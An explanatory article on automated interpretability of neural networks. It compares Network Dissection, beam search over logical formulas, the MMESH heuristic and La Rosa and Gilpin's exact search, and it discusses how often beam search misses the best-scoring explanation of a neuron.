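# Search Cost and Missed Hypotheses in Automated Interpretability

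## How a search for explanations works, and how it can miss

Automated interpretability uses software to find readable explanations of what happens inside a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose numerical settings are learned from data rather than chosen by a programmer. Nobody writes down what each step is for, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. The software searches for an explanation by generating candidates, comparing each with the network's behaviour, and returning the best one it finds. There are usually more possible explanations than any computer can check, so most tools examine only some of them and may miss a good one.

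### Neurons, probing datasets and circuits

The neuron, or unit, is the smallest part of a network that researchers commonly try to explain. It combines numbers from earlier units into a single number, called its activation. In convolutional networks that process images, a neuron repeats the same calculation at every position, so one image yields a grid of activations. The neuron "fires" wherever its activation passes a chosen threshold.

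To learn what makes a neuron fire, researchers run the network on a probing dataset, a collection of inputs labeled with what each one contains and where. This dataset serves only for the analysis and need not be the data that trained the network (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025, *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*).

Other explanations concern many parts working together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They attributed most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words. A subgraph of the network proposed to produce a given behaviour is called a circuit. They tested their circuit by replacing the output of each attention head outside it with that head's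 average output over similar sentences about unrelated names. The model then kept 87% of its original preference for the right name over the wrong one.

Researchers can do this by hand for one behaviour in one small model, but not for a large one. Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that models with billions of parameters have millions of neurons, and there is no accepted method for choosing which ones to study. Researchers can therefore overlook a relevant neuron before they start searching for an explanation.

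### Language, score and search

Every automated method has three parts. Its hypothesis language is the set of explanations it can express, which depends on its basic concepts and how it can combine them. Its score measures how well a candidate explanation fits the network's behaviour, and the method uses it to rank candidates. Its search procedure determines which candidates are scored.

The same parts appear whatever is being studied. For a neuron, *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) defines the task as picking the description that most closely matches the neuron's firing from a space of descriptions. For a circuit, the language consists of subgraphs, and the score measures how well a subgraph alone reproduces the behaviour. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples, has kept the parts separate for decades.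 The survey *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) lists restricting the language and choosing a search method as different decisions for anyone building a system. The separation matters because a user who gets a poor explanation usually cannot tell which part is at fault.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the simplest method of this kind, which shares the paper's name. Its language contains single concepts and nothing else. There are 1,197 of them, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and they come from Broden, a probing dataset that merges several labelled image collections. The method runs as follows:

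1. Pass every Broden image through the network and record each neuron's activations.
2. Set each neuron's threshold so that it fires at the top 0.5% of locations across the dataset.
3. Enlarge the activation grid to the size of the image and mark each pixel as firing or not.
4. Score the neuron against every concept.
5. Return the concept with the highest score, and count the neuron as a detector of it if the score exceeds 0.04.

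The score is intersection over union, or IoU. Write $M_k(x)$ for the pixels of image $x$ where neuron $k$ fires and $L_c(x)$ for the pixels with the label $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}(k,c)=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

La Rosa and Gilpin give an example with six pixels, where a neuron fires on pixels 1, 2 and 3. A concept that covers pixels 1, 2 and 4 has an IoU of 0.5, because two pixels are in both sets and four are in at least one. A concept that covers pixels 1, 2, 5 and 6 includes the same two firing pixels but one more non-firing pixel, so its IoU is 0.4. A concept that covered all six pixels would include every firing pixel, but its IoU would still be only 0.5.

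Network Dissection tests every neuron against every concept. For the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that makes about 306,000 scores, which is feasible. Because the search is exhaustive, any errors must come from the method's language or its score. Bau and colleagues took the AlexNet neurons that people had found interpretable and asked raters whether a given phrase described the images that excited each neuron most. In the last convolutional layer, the raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The paper attributes the 37% to Broden, whose colours and textures gave good matches for only a minority of the neurons in that layer.

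*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the cut-off of 0.04 as surprisingly low and notes that the original paper never justifies it. Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks by interpretability stays stable when the cut-off changes. This supports comparisons between networks, but it does little to show that the label on any one neuron is correct.

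### Three ways to miss an explanation

Suppose that some explanation of a neuron is the right one. A method can fail to return it in three ways:

- The explanation is *inexpressible*: the language cannot state it.
- The explanation is *unreached*: the language can state it, but the search never tests it.
- The explanation is *outscored*: the search tests it, and another candidate scores higher.

Mu and Andreas found an inexpressible explanation in a network that recognises scenes. One neuron fires on vertical rails, but Broden has no label for them. Their method, which can join several concepts into a formula, returned "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A person who looks at the images can guess what the three have in common. However, the formula has a respectable score of 0.12, and nothing in the output marks it as a stand-in.

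Circuits have the same problem. Wang and colleagues allowed only attention heads into their circuit and left the network's other main component, the MLP layers, untouched. When they knocked out every MLP layer except the first, the model could no longer do the task, so those layers contribute something that a circuit made only of attention heads cannot represent.

Beam search, the usual shortcut for finding formulas, can miss the best one because it builds them one concept at a time and keeps only a few of the best at each step. For one neuron that La Rosa and Gilpin examined, it returned "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while an exact search of the same language found "(white AND table) OR sink", at 0.040. Beam search returns the best candidate it has tested, so it cannot have tested the second formula. It must have dropped "white AND table" at an earlier step, before it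 could add "OR sink". The scores are close, but the formulas differ in meaning, since only the second covers sinks that are not white.

A correct explanation can lose to a worse one that scores higher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a neuron detects sky, which fills 10% of all pixels, and the neuron counts as firing only at its top 0.5% of activations. Even if all of these fall in sky, the explanation "sky" has an IoU of only 0.5/10, or 0.05. Suppose a rarer concept, "kite", fills 0.5% of pixels and overlaps a tenth of the firing. The overlap is 0.05% of pixels and the union is 0.95%, so "kite" wins with an IoU of 0.053. This happens because the firing threshold is strict and the score penalises every unmatched pixel.

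Real cases are harder to establish because they need evidence about the right explanation that does not come from the score. Bau and colleagues show a neuron that human annotators called a "windows" detector and the method labelled "chequered". If Broden's label for windows was among the losing candidates, as seems likely, either the score or the annotators were wrong. More IoU values will not settle which, but intervening on the network might. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticizes Network Dissection for skipping this step, because a match between a neuron and a concept does not show that removing the neuron would change how the network handles the concept.

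More computing power fixes only the unreached misses, where the search never tested the right explanation. A longer search tests more candidates from the same language and scores them the same way. It can't find "vertical rails", which is not in the vocabulary, or recover "sky", which the search has already tested and rejected, because adding candidates can't improve its rank. A longer search can even make the answer worse if a narrow search returned the right explanation only because it never reached a wrong explanation with a higher score.

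Computing power can also be used for labelling. A model can annotate new concepts or new images, which might fix the other two kinds of miss. But this changes the language or the evidence and gives the search more to get through, so fixing an inexpressible miss can produce unreached ones. Cropper and Dumančić describe the same problem in logic programming, where too little background knowledge may leave a good hypothesis out of the language, and too much enlarges the space of hypotheses and makes learning worse.

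### Complete search and optimal search

Textbook treatments of search, such as the COMP90054 course notes *02 Search Algorithms*, distinguish two guarantees. A complete search always finds an acceptable hypothesis if the language contains one, and an optimal search always returns the highest-scoring hypothesis in the language.

A neuron from Mu and Andreas shows the difference between a complete search and an optimal one. Its IoU is 0.006 with "blue", 0.08 with "river" and 0.14 with "water". Suppose the language contains only these three concepts, and any IoU above 0.04 is acceptable. A search that checks them alphabetically and stops at the first acceptable one returns "river". This search is complete because it would have checked the whole list if necessary, but it is not optimal because "water" scores higher. Network Dissection always checks the whole list, so it is both complete and optimal.

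Beam search is neither. In the tables and sinks example, if the threshold for acceptability is 0.038, beam search reports that no acceptable formula exists, although the language contains one.

When the same score decides which candidates are acceptable and ranks them, every optimal search is also complete, because if the best candidate fails, they all do. Logic programming often uses two different standards. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) defines a solution as a program that gets every example right, and an optimal solution as the smallest such program. The paper's system, Popper, is guaranteed to find the smallest one, but Aleph, an older system, is not.

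Neither guarantee helps with an inexpressible or an outscored explanation. An optimal search for the sky neuron is guaranteed to answer "kite".

### Other meanings of "complete"

The literature also applies "complete" to the explanations themselves, in at least three senses, and none of them follows from having a complete search.

In logic programming, "complete" describes a hypothesis. Cropper and Dumančić call a hypothesis complete if, together with the background facts, it logically implies every positive example, and consistent if it implies no negative one. In their example, Alice is happy, while Bob, Claire and Dave are not. Alice and Bob are lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. The rule "lego builders are happy" is complete because it covers Alice, but inconsistent because it also covers Bob. "Estate agents are happy" is incomplete because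 it does not cover Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" is both complete and consistent, however it was found. *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) calls its own search incomplete because it can find low-cost hypotheses for single examples and overlook a higher-cost one that implies them all, which would be a complete hypothesis in Cropper and Dumančić's sense.

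For circuits, completeness is about what happens under damage. Wang and colleagues imagine a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them to succeed. Either circuit alone reproduces the behaviour, so either would pass a test of faithfulness, yet each leaves out half of the mechanism. Their remedy is to remove the same parts from the circuit and from the full model and see whether the two still agree. Write $F$ for the average preference for the right name, $M$ for the model and $C$ for the circuit. The circuit is complete if

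$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of parts of the circuit. The worry was not hypothetical. When they knocked out all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the preference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had seemed to matter little took over the job.

Even with eight of these backup heads included, the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The number of possible sets $K$ grows exponentially, so the team could test only a sample. Neither random sets nor the removal of whole classes of heads produced a large disagreement. A greedy procedure that built $K$ one part at a time to maximize the disagreement reached 3.09, compared with a preference of 3.56 in the intact model. Checking a circuit for completeness is therefore also a search, and here the greedy procedure found a failure that the simpler methods missed.

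The last sense of completeness is how much of a neuron's activity a description covers. Network Dissection and most of its successors look only at the top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, object that this leaves explanations "lacking completeness". In their preliminary experiments, the network used several ranges of activation in its decisions, and moving the threshold changed the labels. Network Dissection's descriptions are therefore incomplete in this sense, even though its search is complete and optimal. La Rosa and colleagues instead sort a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters, from weak to strong, and search for a separate formula for each. Running the standard beam search on every cluster was too slow to be practical, so they devised a faster search.

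## Beam search over logical descriptions of neurons

Network Dissection gives each neuron one concept from a list, but many neurons respond to something that takes several concepts to describe. In 2020 Mu and Andreas extended the method to join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. This made the space of descriptions far too large to check in full, so they used beam search. Most later work on logical descriptions of neurons does the same.

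### The method step by step

Their main experiment used ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes such as streets and kitchens. They explained the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, using 1,105 concepts from Broden that cover scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, the method works as follows:

1. Score every single concept by IoU, with the same top-0.5% threshold as Network Dissection, and keep the best ten. These form the beam.
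2. Extend each formula in the beam by one more concept, using AND, OR and NOT.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best ten.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to a maximum length, counted in concepts, and return the formula with the highest score.

For unit 483, the "water" neuron from earlier, "water" alone has an IoU of 0.14. The search first extends this to "water OR river", at 0.15, and then to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", at 0.16. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same formula for the same neuron has an IoU of 0.13, with no explanation of the difference.) "NOT blue" alone scores only 0.004, because most of the world is not blue. The search adds it because combining it with "water OR river" raises the IoU.

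A little algebra shows when an extra concept helps. Suppose a formula covers $I$ of the locations where the neuron fires, and $U$ locations are in the formula, the firing or both, so that its IoU is $I/U$. Joining another concept with OR brings in $i$ more firing locations and $e$ locations where the neuron does not fire. The firing locations were already in the union, so the new score is

$$\frac{I+i}{U+e},\quad\text{which is higher than } \frac{I}{U} \text{ exactly when } \frac{i}{e}>\frac{I}{U}.$$

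When a formula's score is 0.14, adding a concept with OR raises the score if the concept brings in more than one firing location for every seven non-firing ones. Excluding a concept with AND NOT raises the score if the ratio of firing to non-firing locations it removes is below the current score. A low score therefore makes it easier for OR to help and harder for AND NOT, so a formula can easily grow by using OR to collect concepts that overlap the firing only slightly.

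### What the longer formulas showed

Adding concepts can correct a misleading label. Network Dissection labels unit 106 a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The score rises to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. Mu and Andreas conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except those for football.

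Across the layer, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Raising the limit beyond ten added little. Some of the rise was almost inevitable, because a higher limit still allows shorter formulas and so should rarely lower the score. La Rosa and colleagues warn that extra length can artificially inflate IoU.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and their length-10 formulas by hand to see whether the formulas made sense. They judged that 69% of the neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated things. One of the polysemantic neurons had the three-concept formula "operating room OR castle OR bathroom".

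The 88 meaningful neurons fell into three groups:

- For 50 of them, the words in the formula were related, as in "sink OR bathtub OR toilet".
- For 28, the words were unrelated but the images had something visible in common, like the vertical rails described earlier.
- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept down, as in water that is not blue.

The 69/31 split depends on which formulas the search returned. At an IoU of 0.05, the search can add an unrelated concept with OR if the concept brings in just over one location where the neuron fires for every 20 where it doesn't, which could make the neuron look more polysemantic than it is. A better formula outside the beam might also have moved a neuron from one group to the other.

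Mu and Andreas tested their formulas without relying on IoU by editing images. One neuron that fires for non-blue water contributes strongly to the prediction "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction switched to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" and also detects ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room", though only in the network they had analysed. The formulas therefore captured something that the networks use, but these examples are hand-picked and don't show whether a better formula exists for the same neurons.

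The method also works on text. Mu and Andreas applied it to a network that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech in either sentence, and a neuron counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. Many neurons followed crude rules. One fired when the second sentence contained "nobody", a word the network associated with contradiction. Given a picture caption about three women preparing a meal, the network wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

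In the image network, predictions were more accurate when neurons with high IoU were firing (a correlation of 0.31). In the text network, they were less accurate (−0.60), probably because neurons that can be described in a few words are likely to rely on shortcuts.

One neuron in the text network has an IoU of 0.586, far above any of the image examples, yet Mu and Andreas label it "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" in the second. Most sentence pairs probably meet that description, so the formula can overlap heavily with a neuron that fires often, even if it explains little about that neuron.

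Even the length-10 formulas left much of the image network's behaviour unexplained. Mu and Andreas suggest three possible reasons: noisy activations, misfiring neurons, and concepts missing from Broden. They do not list the search, but one reviewer objected that generating formulas heuristically "might limit finding better compositions". Mu and Andreas agreed that beam search only approximates a full enumeration of the formulas, which would be preferable but was intractable. They denied that this made their results hard to reproduce. In the published paper, they also warn against treating a missing explanation as proof that the network does not encode a concept or a bias.

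### How much of the space the search covers

La Rosa and Gilpin give a formula for the size of the space. It assumes that no concept appears twice and that formulas grow by one concept at a time, as they do in beam search. With $m$ concepts, $o$ connectives and a maximum length of $n$, the number of formulas is in effect

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} o^{\,k-1}\,m(m-1)\cdots(m-k+1).$$

Their largest test used 1,198 concepts, the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, and a maximum length of three. That gives 1,198 formulas with one concept, about 4.3 million with two and about 15.4 billion with three. Many are reorderings of each other, such as "sink OR table" and "table OR sink". Counting each meaning once leaves about 6.6 billion.

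Beam search with a width of five scored 53,775 formulas per neuron, or about one in 290,000 possible formulas. A direct count for two rounds of extension gives about 37,000, so the program probably runs an extra round or scores some formulas twice. Mu and Andreas used length 10 for most of their analysis. At that length, their 1,105 concepts give about $5\times10^{34}$ formulas, and a beam of ten would score around 300,000 of them.

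Building formulas one concept at a time also excludes some descriptions completely. Consider a neuron that fires for tables in dining rooms and for beds in hospitals. The natural description, "(table AND dining room) OR (bed AND hospital)", joins two compound parts. A formula built one concept at a time always ends by attaching a single concept, so it can't take this form at any length. Mu and Andreas's language includes such formulas, but their search doesn't reach them. La Rosa and Gilpin build the restriction into the language itself, so even a perfect search of their space would miss this description.

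La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take about 400 million hours per neuron, or some 45,000 years. They assume 0.005 seconds per node (one candidate formula) in a footnote, but the appendices contain no derivation. At that rate, $1.5\times10^{10}$ formulas would take only about 21,000 hours.

The larger figure seems to come from counting operations instead of formulas. Earlier in the paper, they estimate that a full search in Mu and Andreas's setting takes $2.8\times10^{14}$ operations. This number counts comparisons of individual values, and each formula requires thousands of them. Multiplying it by 0.005 seconds gives 390 million hours, which matches the published estimate but applies the time for a whole formula to every comparison.

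| What is counted | Number | Seconds each | Hours per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas, at the assumed speed | $1.5\times10^{10}$ | 0.005 | 21,000 |
| Formulas, at the measured speed of plain beam search | $1.5\times10^{10}$ | 0.11 | 470,000 |
| Operations, at the speed assumed for formulas | $2.8\times10^{14}$ | 0.005 | 390 million |

Two other details support this reading. The paper gives the same 400 million hours for a dataset with 847 concepts, although its search space is only about a third as large. It also estimates 140 seconds for a dataset with 25 concepts. Scaling that estimate up by the number of formulas gives about 4,800 hours for the largest dataset, much closer to 21,000 than to 400 million.

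The measured speed in the table comes from the beam search, which scored 53,775 formulas in 5,929 seconds. At that rate, a full check of one neuron would take 54 years on one machine, or about 20 days on a thousand. That is too slow for routine use. Researchers with enough computers could check a few neurons exhaustively at this formula length, but such a check is impossible at length 10.

### A failure small enough to work by hand

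A search that tests one formula in 290,000 could still find the best one almost every time if good formulas always grew out of good beginnings. A small invented example shows how this can fail. A neuron fires at four locations, and the language has four concepts:

| Concept | Locations where the neuron fires | Other locations | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | all 4 | 16 | 4/20 = 0.2 |
| B | all 4 | 16, none shared with A | 4/20 = 0.2 |
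| C | 2 | 1, outside A and B | 2/5 = 0.4 |
| D | the other 2 | 1, outside A, B and C | 2/5 = 0.4 |

The best explanation is "A AND B". The two concepts share only the four firing locations, so the formula matches the neuron exactly and has an IoU of 1.0. Each concept scores badly alone because it also covers 16 locations where the neuron does not fire.

A beam of width two keeps C and D after the first round and drops A and B. In the second round it extends C and D. The best result is "C OR D", which covers all four firing locations and two others, for an IoU of 0.67. The search never forms "A AND B" because the beam contains neither A nor B. A beam of width three also keeps either A or B, which are tied, and combines it with the other in the next round to find the perfect formula, "A AND B".

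If the limit is three concepts, the narrow beam can extend "C OR D" to "(C OR D) AND A", which removes the two stray locations and also scores 1.0. But on a new image where A and B overlap and neither C nor D is present, "A AND B" predicts that the neuron will fire and "(C OR D) AND A" predicts that it won't. A researcher couldn't tell from the scores on the probing dataset that the search had missed anything.

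The extra length does not always restore the score. Suppose C's stray location lies inside A, and D's lies inside B. Each concept keeps its original score, but "(C OR D) AND A" now includes one stray location. With three concepts, a beam of width two can reach at most 0.8, while "A AND B" still scores 1.0.

Beam search can find a formula only if its concepts can be added in some order that keeps every intermediate formula in the beam. Unit 483 meets this condition, since "water" and "water OR river" both score well. Beam search is more likely to miss a conjunction of two broad concepts, because each concept alone may cover too much to score well. In real networks, La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search missed the optimal formula for roughly 10% to 40% of neurons, depending on the network.

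### Explaining more than the strongest activations

The image experiments above covered only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. To cover the rest, La Rosa and colleagues developed Clustered Compositional Explanations, which splits the activations into five ranges using k-means clustering, searches each range separately, and returns a three-concept formula for each.

In ResNet-18, the weakest activation range had the highest mean IoU, at 0.27, and the strongest had the lowest, at 0.09. But the formulas for the weakest range were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and the same few appeared for many neurons. La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks as a control and got formulas of this kind for every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search produces when activations are essentially random. In the trained network, default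 labels accounted for 93% of the weakest ranges and 37% of the next weakest, but almost none of the three strongest.

This control casts serious doubt on IoU as a measure of quality. Weak activations and common colours both cover a large part of each image, so they overlap a good deal by chance. A score of 0.27 for a default label can therefore be weaker evidence of quality than 0.09 for a specific one.

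The stronger activation ranges were more informative. Some neurons became more specific as their activation rose, including one that responded to streets in narrower and narrower contexts. Others responded to different subjects in different ranges, including one whose formulas were about windmills, closets and amusement parks.

La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and classed about 85% as polysemantic, compared with 31% in Mu and Andreas's study. La Rosa and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting a neuron as monosemantic only if its formulas were related across all five activation ranges, and they describe the judgement as subjective. Even so, the gap suggests that many neurons with a coherent description at their strongest activations respond to other things at weaker ones.

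### Making beam search cheaper

Searching five ranges takes at least five times as long as searching one. Plain beam search took more than an hour per neuron for a single range, so searching five ranges for all 512 neurons in the layer would take over 2,500 hours. La Rosa and colleagues reduced the search time with MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic), which estimates a formula's score before the program computes it exactly.

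An exact score requires combining the concepts' masks, pixel by pixel, on every image. MMESH works from a few numbers per image instead: the size of each part of the formula, how many firing pixels each part covers, and two rectangles for each part. One rectangle encloses the whole part and the other fits inside it. From these it calculates the largest possible overlap with the firing, $\hat I$, and a lower estimate of the formula's size, $\hat S$. If $M$ is the number of firing pixels, the estimated score is

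$$\widehat{\mathrm{IoU}}=\frac{\sum \hat I}{\sum M+\sum \hat S-\sum \hat I},$$

where the sums run over all images. The bounds depend on the connective:

- **OR:** the overlap is at most the sum of the two parts' overlaps, and never more than $M$. The size is at least that of the larger part, and more if the outer rectangles show that the parts cannot overlap much.
- **AND:** the overlap is at most the smaller of the two overlaps. The inner rectangles can show that the parts must share some area, which sets a minimum size.
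- **AND NOT:** the overlap is at most that of the first part, and at most the number of firing pixels outside the second. The size is at least that of the first part minus the most that the two could share.

In the four-location example, "A OR B" covers 36 locations and has a true IoU of 4/36, or 0.11. If the rectangles don't narrow the estimate, MMESH uses the size "A OR B" would have if A and B coincided, which is 20, and estimates an IoU of 0.2. If the beam is already full of formulas scoring above 0.2, the search can discard "A OR B" without combining the masks.

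This is safe because the estimate never falls below the true score. La Rosa and colleagues prove this property, which makes MMESH an admissible heuristic. However, the guarantee covers only the formulas that the current beam can produce in the next round. MMESH estimates the score of "C OR D", for example, but not the best score among the longer formulas that later rounds could build from it. It also isn't applied to extensions of a concept that the beam has dropped. With a beam width of two, a search guided by MMESH misses "A AND B" just as plain beam search does.

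Over 100 random neurons, plain beam search computed an average of 39,656 exact scores per neuron, and the MMESH version computed 129. A simpler version that estimated the overlap but not the formula's size computed 5,990, so the size estimates matter a great deal. The time per neuron fell from over an hour to under two minutes. At that speed, searching five ranges for every neuron in the layer would take about 85 hours at most.

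La Rosa and Gilpin later confirmed that plain and guided beam searches return the same solutions. They also found that MMESH was slower with only 25 concepts, taking 10 seconds per neuron compared with 3 for the plain search, because preparing the estimates took more time than it saved.

Researchers could use the saved time to run a wider beam, which lets the search reach more formulas. On the dataset with 847 concepts, MMESH with a width of 20 took under 3 minutes per neuron, while plain beam search with a width of 5 took 7.5 minutes. But a beam with a width of 20 still covers only around 150,000 of about 5.5 billion formulas. And for any fixed width, adding enough concepts like C and D to the four-location example will push A and B out of the beam again.

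## Exact search, and how often beam search falls short

The output of a beam search doesn't show whether it missed the best formula, so measuring how often it does requires finding the best formula for the same neurons with another method. La Rosa and Gilpin built the first search that can do this, in a paper that first appeared in 2025 and went to the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. For formulas of up to three concepts, their program rules out nearly all of the 15 billion candidates without scoring them and still always returns one with the highest possible IoU.

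### Bounding a score without computing it

To discard a partial formula safely, a program needs an upper limit on the score of every longer formula that could be built from it. MMESH, the earlier heuristic from La Rosa and colleagues, gives such a limit only for the next step, but the exact search needs one that covers every step up to the maximum length.

La Rosa and Gilpin start by splitting the locations in the probing dataset into those with one label and those with several. A pixel labelled only "sink" is in the first group, and a pixel labelled "sink", "white" and "kitchen" is in the second. For a given formula, let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the firing locations it covers in the two groups, and $E_1$ and $E_2$ the non-firing locations it covers. If the neuron fires at $N$ locations in total, then

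$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{I_1+I_2}{N+E_1+E_2}.$$

This is the ordinary IoU with its terms separated. It requires that a formula never cover a location where none of its concepts is present, which holds for formulas built with OR, AND and AND NOT.

The split helps because two concepts can never share a location that has only one label. The program can therefore work out $I_1$ and $E_1$ for a combined formula by simple arithmetic, without looking at any image. Only $I_2$ and $E_2$ are uncertain, and the program sets limits on them from the counts for each part:

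| Connective | One label: exact count | Several labels: most firing locations | Several labels: fewest non-firing locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | A's count plus B's | A's plus B's, up to the number that exist | the larger of the two counts |
| A AND B | zero | the smaller of the two counts | the overlap that lack of room forces |
| A AND NOT B | A's count | A's, up to the number outside B | A's minus B's, or zero |

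If there are ten non-firing locations with several labels, and A covers seven of them and B covers six, then A and B must share at least three for lack of room.

In their conference slides, La Rosa and Gilpin work through the example "dog OR white". Among locations with one label, "dog" covers no firing locations and one non-firing location, and "white" covers one of each, so the combined formula covers exactly one firing and two non-firing locations. Among locations with several labels, each concept covers two firing locations and one non-firing location. Together they cover two to four firing locations and one or two non-firing ones, depending on how much they overlap. If the neuron fires at six locations, four of which have several labels, the IoU of "dog OR white" is between $3/10$ (0.30) and $5/9$ (0.56). A program that has already found a formula scoring 0.6 can therefore reject "dog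 OR white" as a final answer without computing its exact score.

But "dog OR white" might still improve as concepts are added. The program therefore calculates an upper limit as if the remaining concepts were as helpful as any in the dataset. If only OR follows, it takes the concepts that overlap the firing most in each image and adds their overlaps, up to the total number of firing locations. If AND follows, it allows for the possibility that every non-firing location could be removed. When both could follow, it combines the two best cases, which probably no real formula achieves. The limit is therefore often far too high, but never too low.

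### The search, and why its answer is guaranteed

The program keeps a queue of partial and finished formulas, ordered by the highest score each could lead to:

1. Count the firing and non-firing locations for every concept, and put the concepts in the queue with their upper and lower limits.
2. Record the highest lower limit found so far. Some formula is sure to score at least this much, so remove anything whose upper limit falls below it.
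3. Take the entry with the highest upper limit. If that limit is a rough one, calculated from totals over the whole dataset, recalculate it image by image and return the entry to the queue.
4. If the limit is already the finer one and the formula can still grow, extend it with every concept and every connective, and put the results in the queue.
5. If the formula is finished, compute its exact IoU, and keep it if it beats the best so far.
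6. Repeat from step 2 until the queue is empty.

The rough limits let the program handle over a hundred million candidates, and the finer ones reduce how many it has to extend. Computing a formula's exact score also improves the limits on other formulas with the same beginning. For example, the score for "(A OR B) AND C" gives a better limit for "(A OR B) AND D". La Rosa and Gilpin report that this updates two or three thousand entries per neuron.

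The guarantee holds because every beginning of the best formula has an upper limit at least as high as that formula's score. The threshold for removal is a score that some formula actually reaches, so it can't be higher than the best formula's score. The program therefore never discards the best formula's beginning in favour of a worse formula, and it doesn't stop while any remaining beginning could still lead to a better score.

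In the four-location example from the previous section, a beam of width two drops "A" because of its low score. The exact search keeps "A" because "A" has an upper limit of 1.0: it covers every firing location, and an AND could remove all 16 stray locations.

### What exact search costs

La Rosa and Gilpin timed the program on 50 random neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, using one graphics card and three probing datasets. Cityscapes has 25 concepts and the extended ADE20K has 847, and neither has overlapping labels. Broden has 1,198 concepts that often overlap, since one pixel can be labelled with a colour, an object and a scene. "Guided beam" is a beam search that uses the new limits to skip candidates, as MMESH does.

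| Probing dataset | Exact search | Plain beam search | Guided beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.08 s | 2.8 s | 0.17 s |
| ADE20K | 91 s | 450 s | 12 s |
| Broden | 5,768 s | 5,929 s | 123 s |

An exact search of 15 billion formulas takes no longer than a beam search that scores 53,775, because it mostly calculates limits, which is much faster than computing exact scores. On Broden, the exact search calculates limits for about 128 million candidates, under 1% of the space, and computes an exact IoU for only 47 on average. It takes about 0.00005 seconds per candidate, compared with about 0.11 seconds per exact score in plain beam search.

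On Broden, exact search took 6,949 seconds per AlexNet neuron, compared with 6,673 for plain beam search. The gap was wider for DenseNet-161, a deeper image network, at 7,699 and 6,556 seconds. The slides describe the saving as a cut from 400 million hours to an hour and a half. If the starting figure is instead 470,000 hours, based on plain beam search's measured speed, the saving is still nearly 300,000-fold.

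At 5,768 seconds each, the 512 neurons in the ResNet layer would take 34 days on one card, although the work is easy to divide among several. The guided beam would take under 18 hours. Widening it also adds little time. On ADE20K, increasing the width from 5 to 20 raised its time from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes per neuron, while MMESH went from 0.62 to 2.84.

Three things slow the exact search down:

- **Overlapping labels.** Moving from ADE20K to Broden makes the space of formulas about three times larger, but the search takes 64 times as long. When no labels overlap, every count is exact and the program needs to score only one finished formula. When few locations have a single label, most of the IoU depends on the uncertain counts and the program can rule out less.
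- **Long formulas.** Each extra concept adds its best possible contribution to the upper limit. With no cap on length the limit would rise to 1 for everything, and the program could discard nothing. Even at length three, La Rosa and Gilpin found that the search behaves much like breadth-first search, working through the short formulas before the longer ones. They ran the exact search only up to three concepts, while Mu and Andreas's beam search went up to ten.
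- **Neurons that match nothing well.** If every formula scores badly, many of them have similar limits and the queue grows very large.

For the last problem, La Rosa and Gilpin suggest running beam search first, then exact search only on neurons that look interpretable, meaning those with an IoU of at least 0.04. This saves time on the neurons where a better answer would matter least. But beam search may underestimate the IoU used for screening. For example, the screening would exclude the neuron for tables and sinks, which reaches 0.040 only with exact search.

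### How often the two searches disagree

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the two searches on Broden, with a limit of three concepts and a beam width of five. Mu and Andreas used a width of ten for their published labels, so the results don't directly give the error rate of those labels. A wider beam would probably miss less, but not certainly, because new candidates can push a good partial formula out of the beam.

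The slides give results for four networks, including EfficientViT, a transformer. They also show the share of disagreements that are ties, where the two formulas differ but have the same IoU. The last column excludes ties.

| Network | Explanations that differ | Ties, as a share of these | Beam search scores strictly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 17% | about 7% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 2% | about 23% |
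| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 27% | about 28% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 8% | about 24% |

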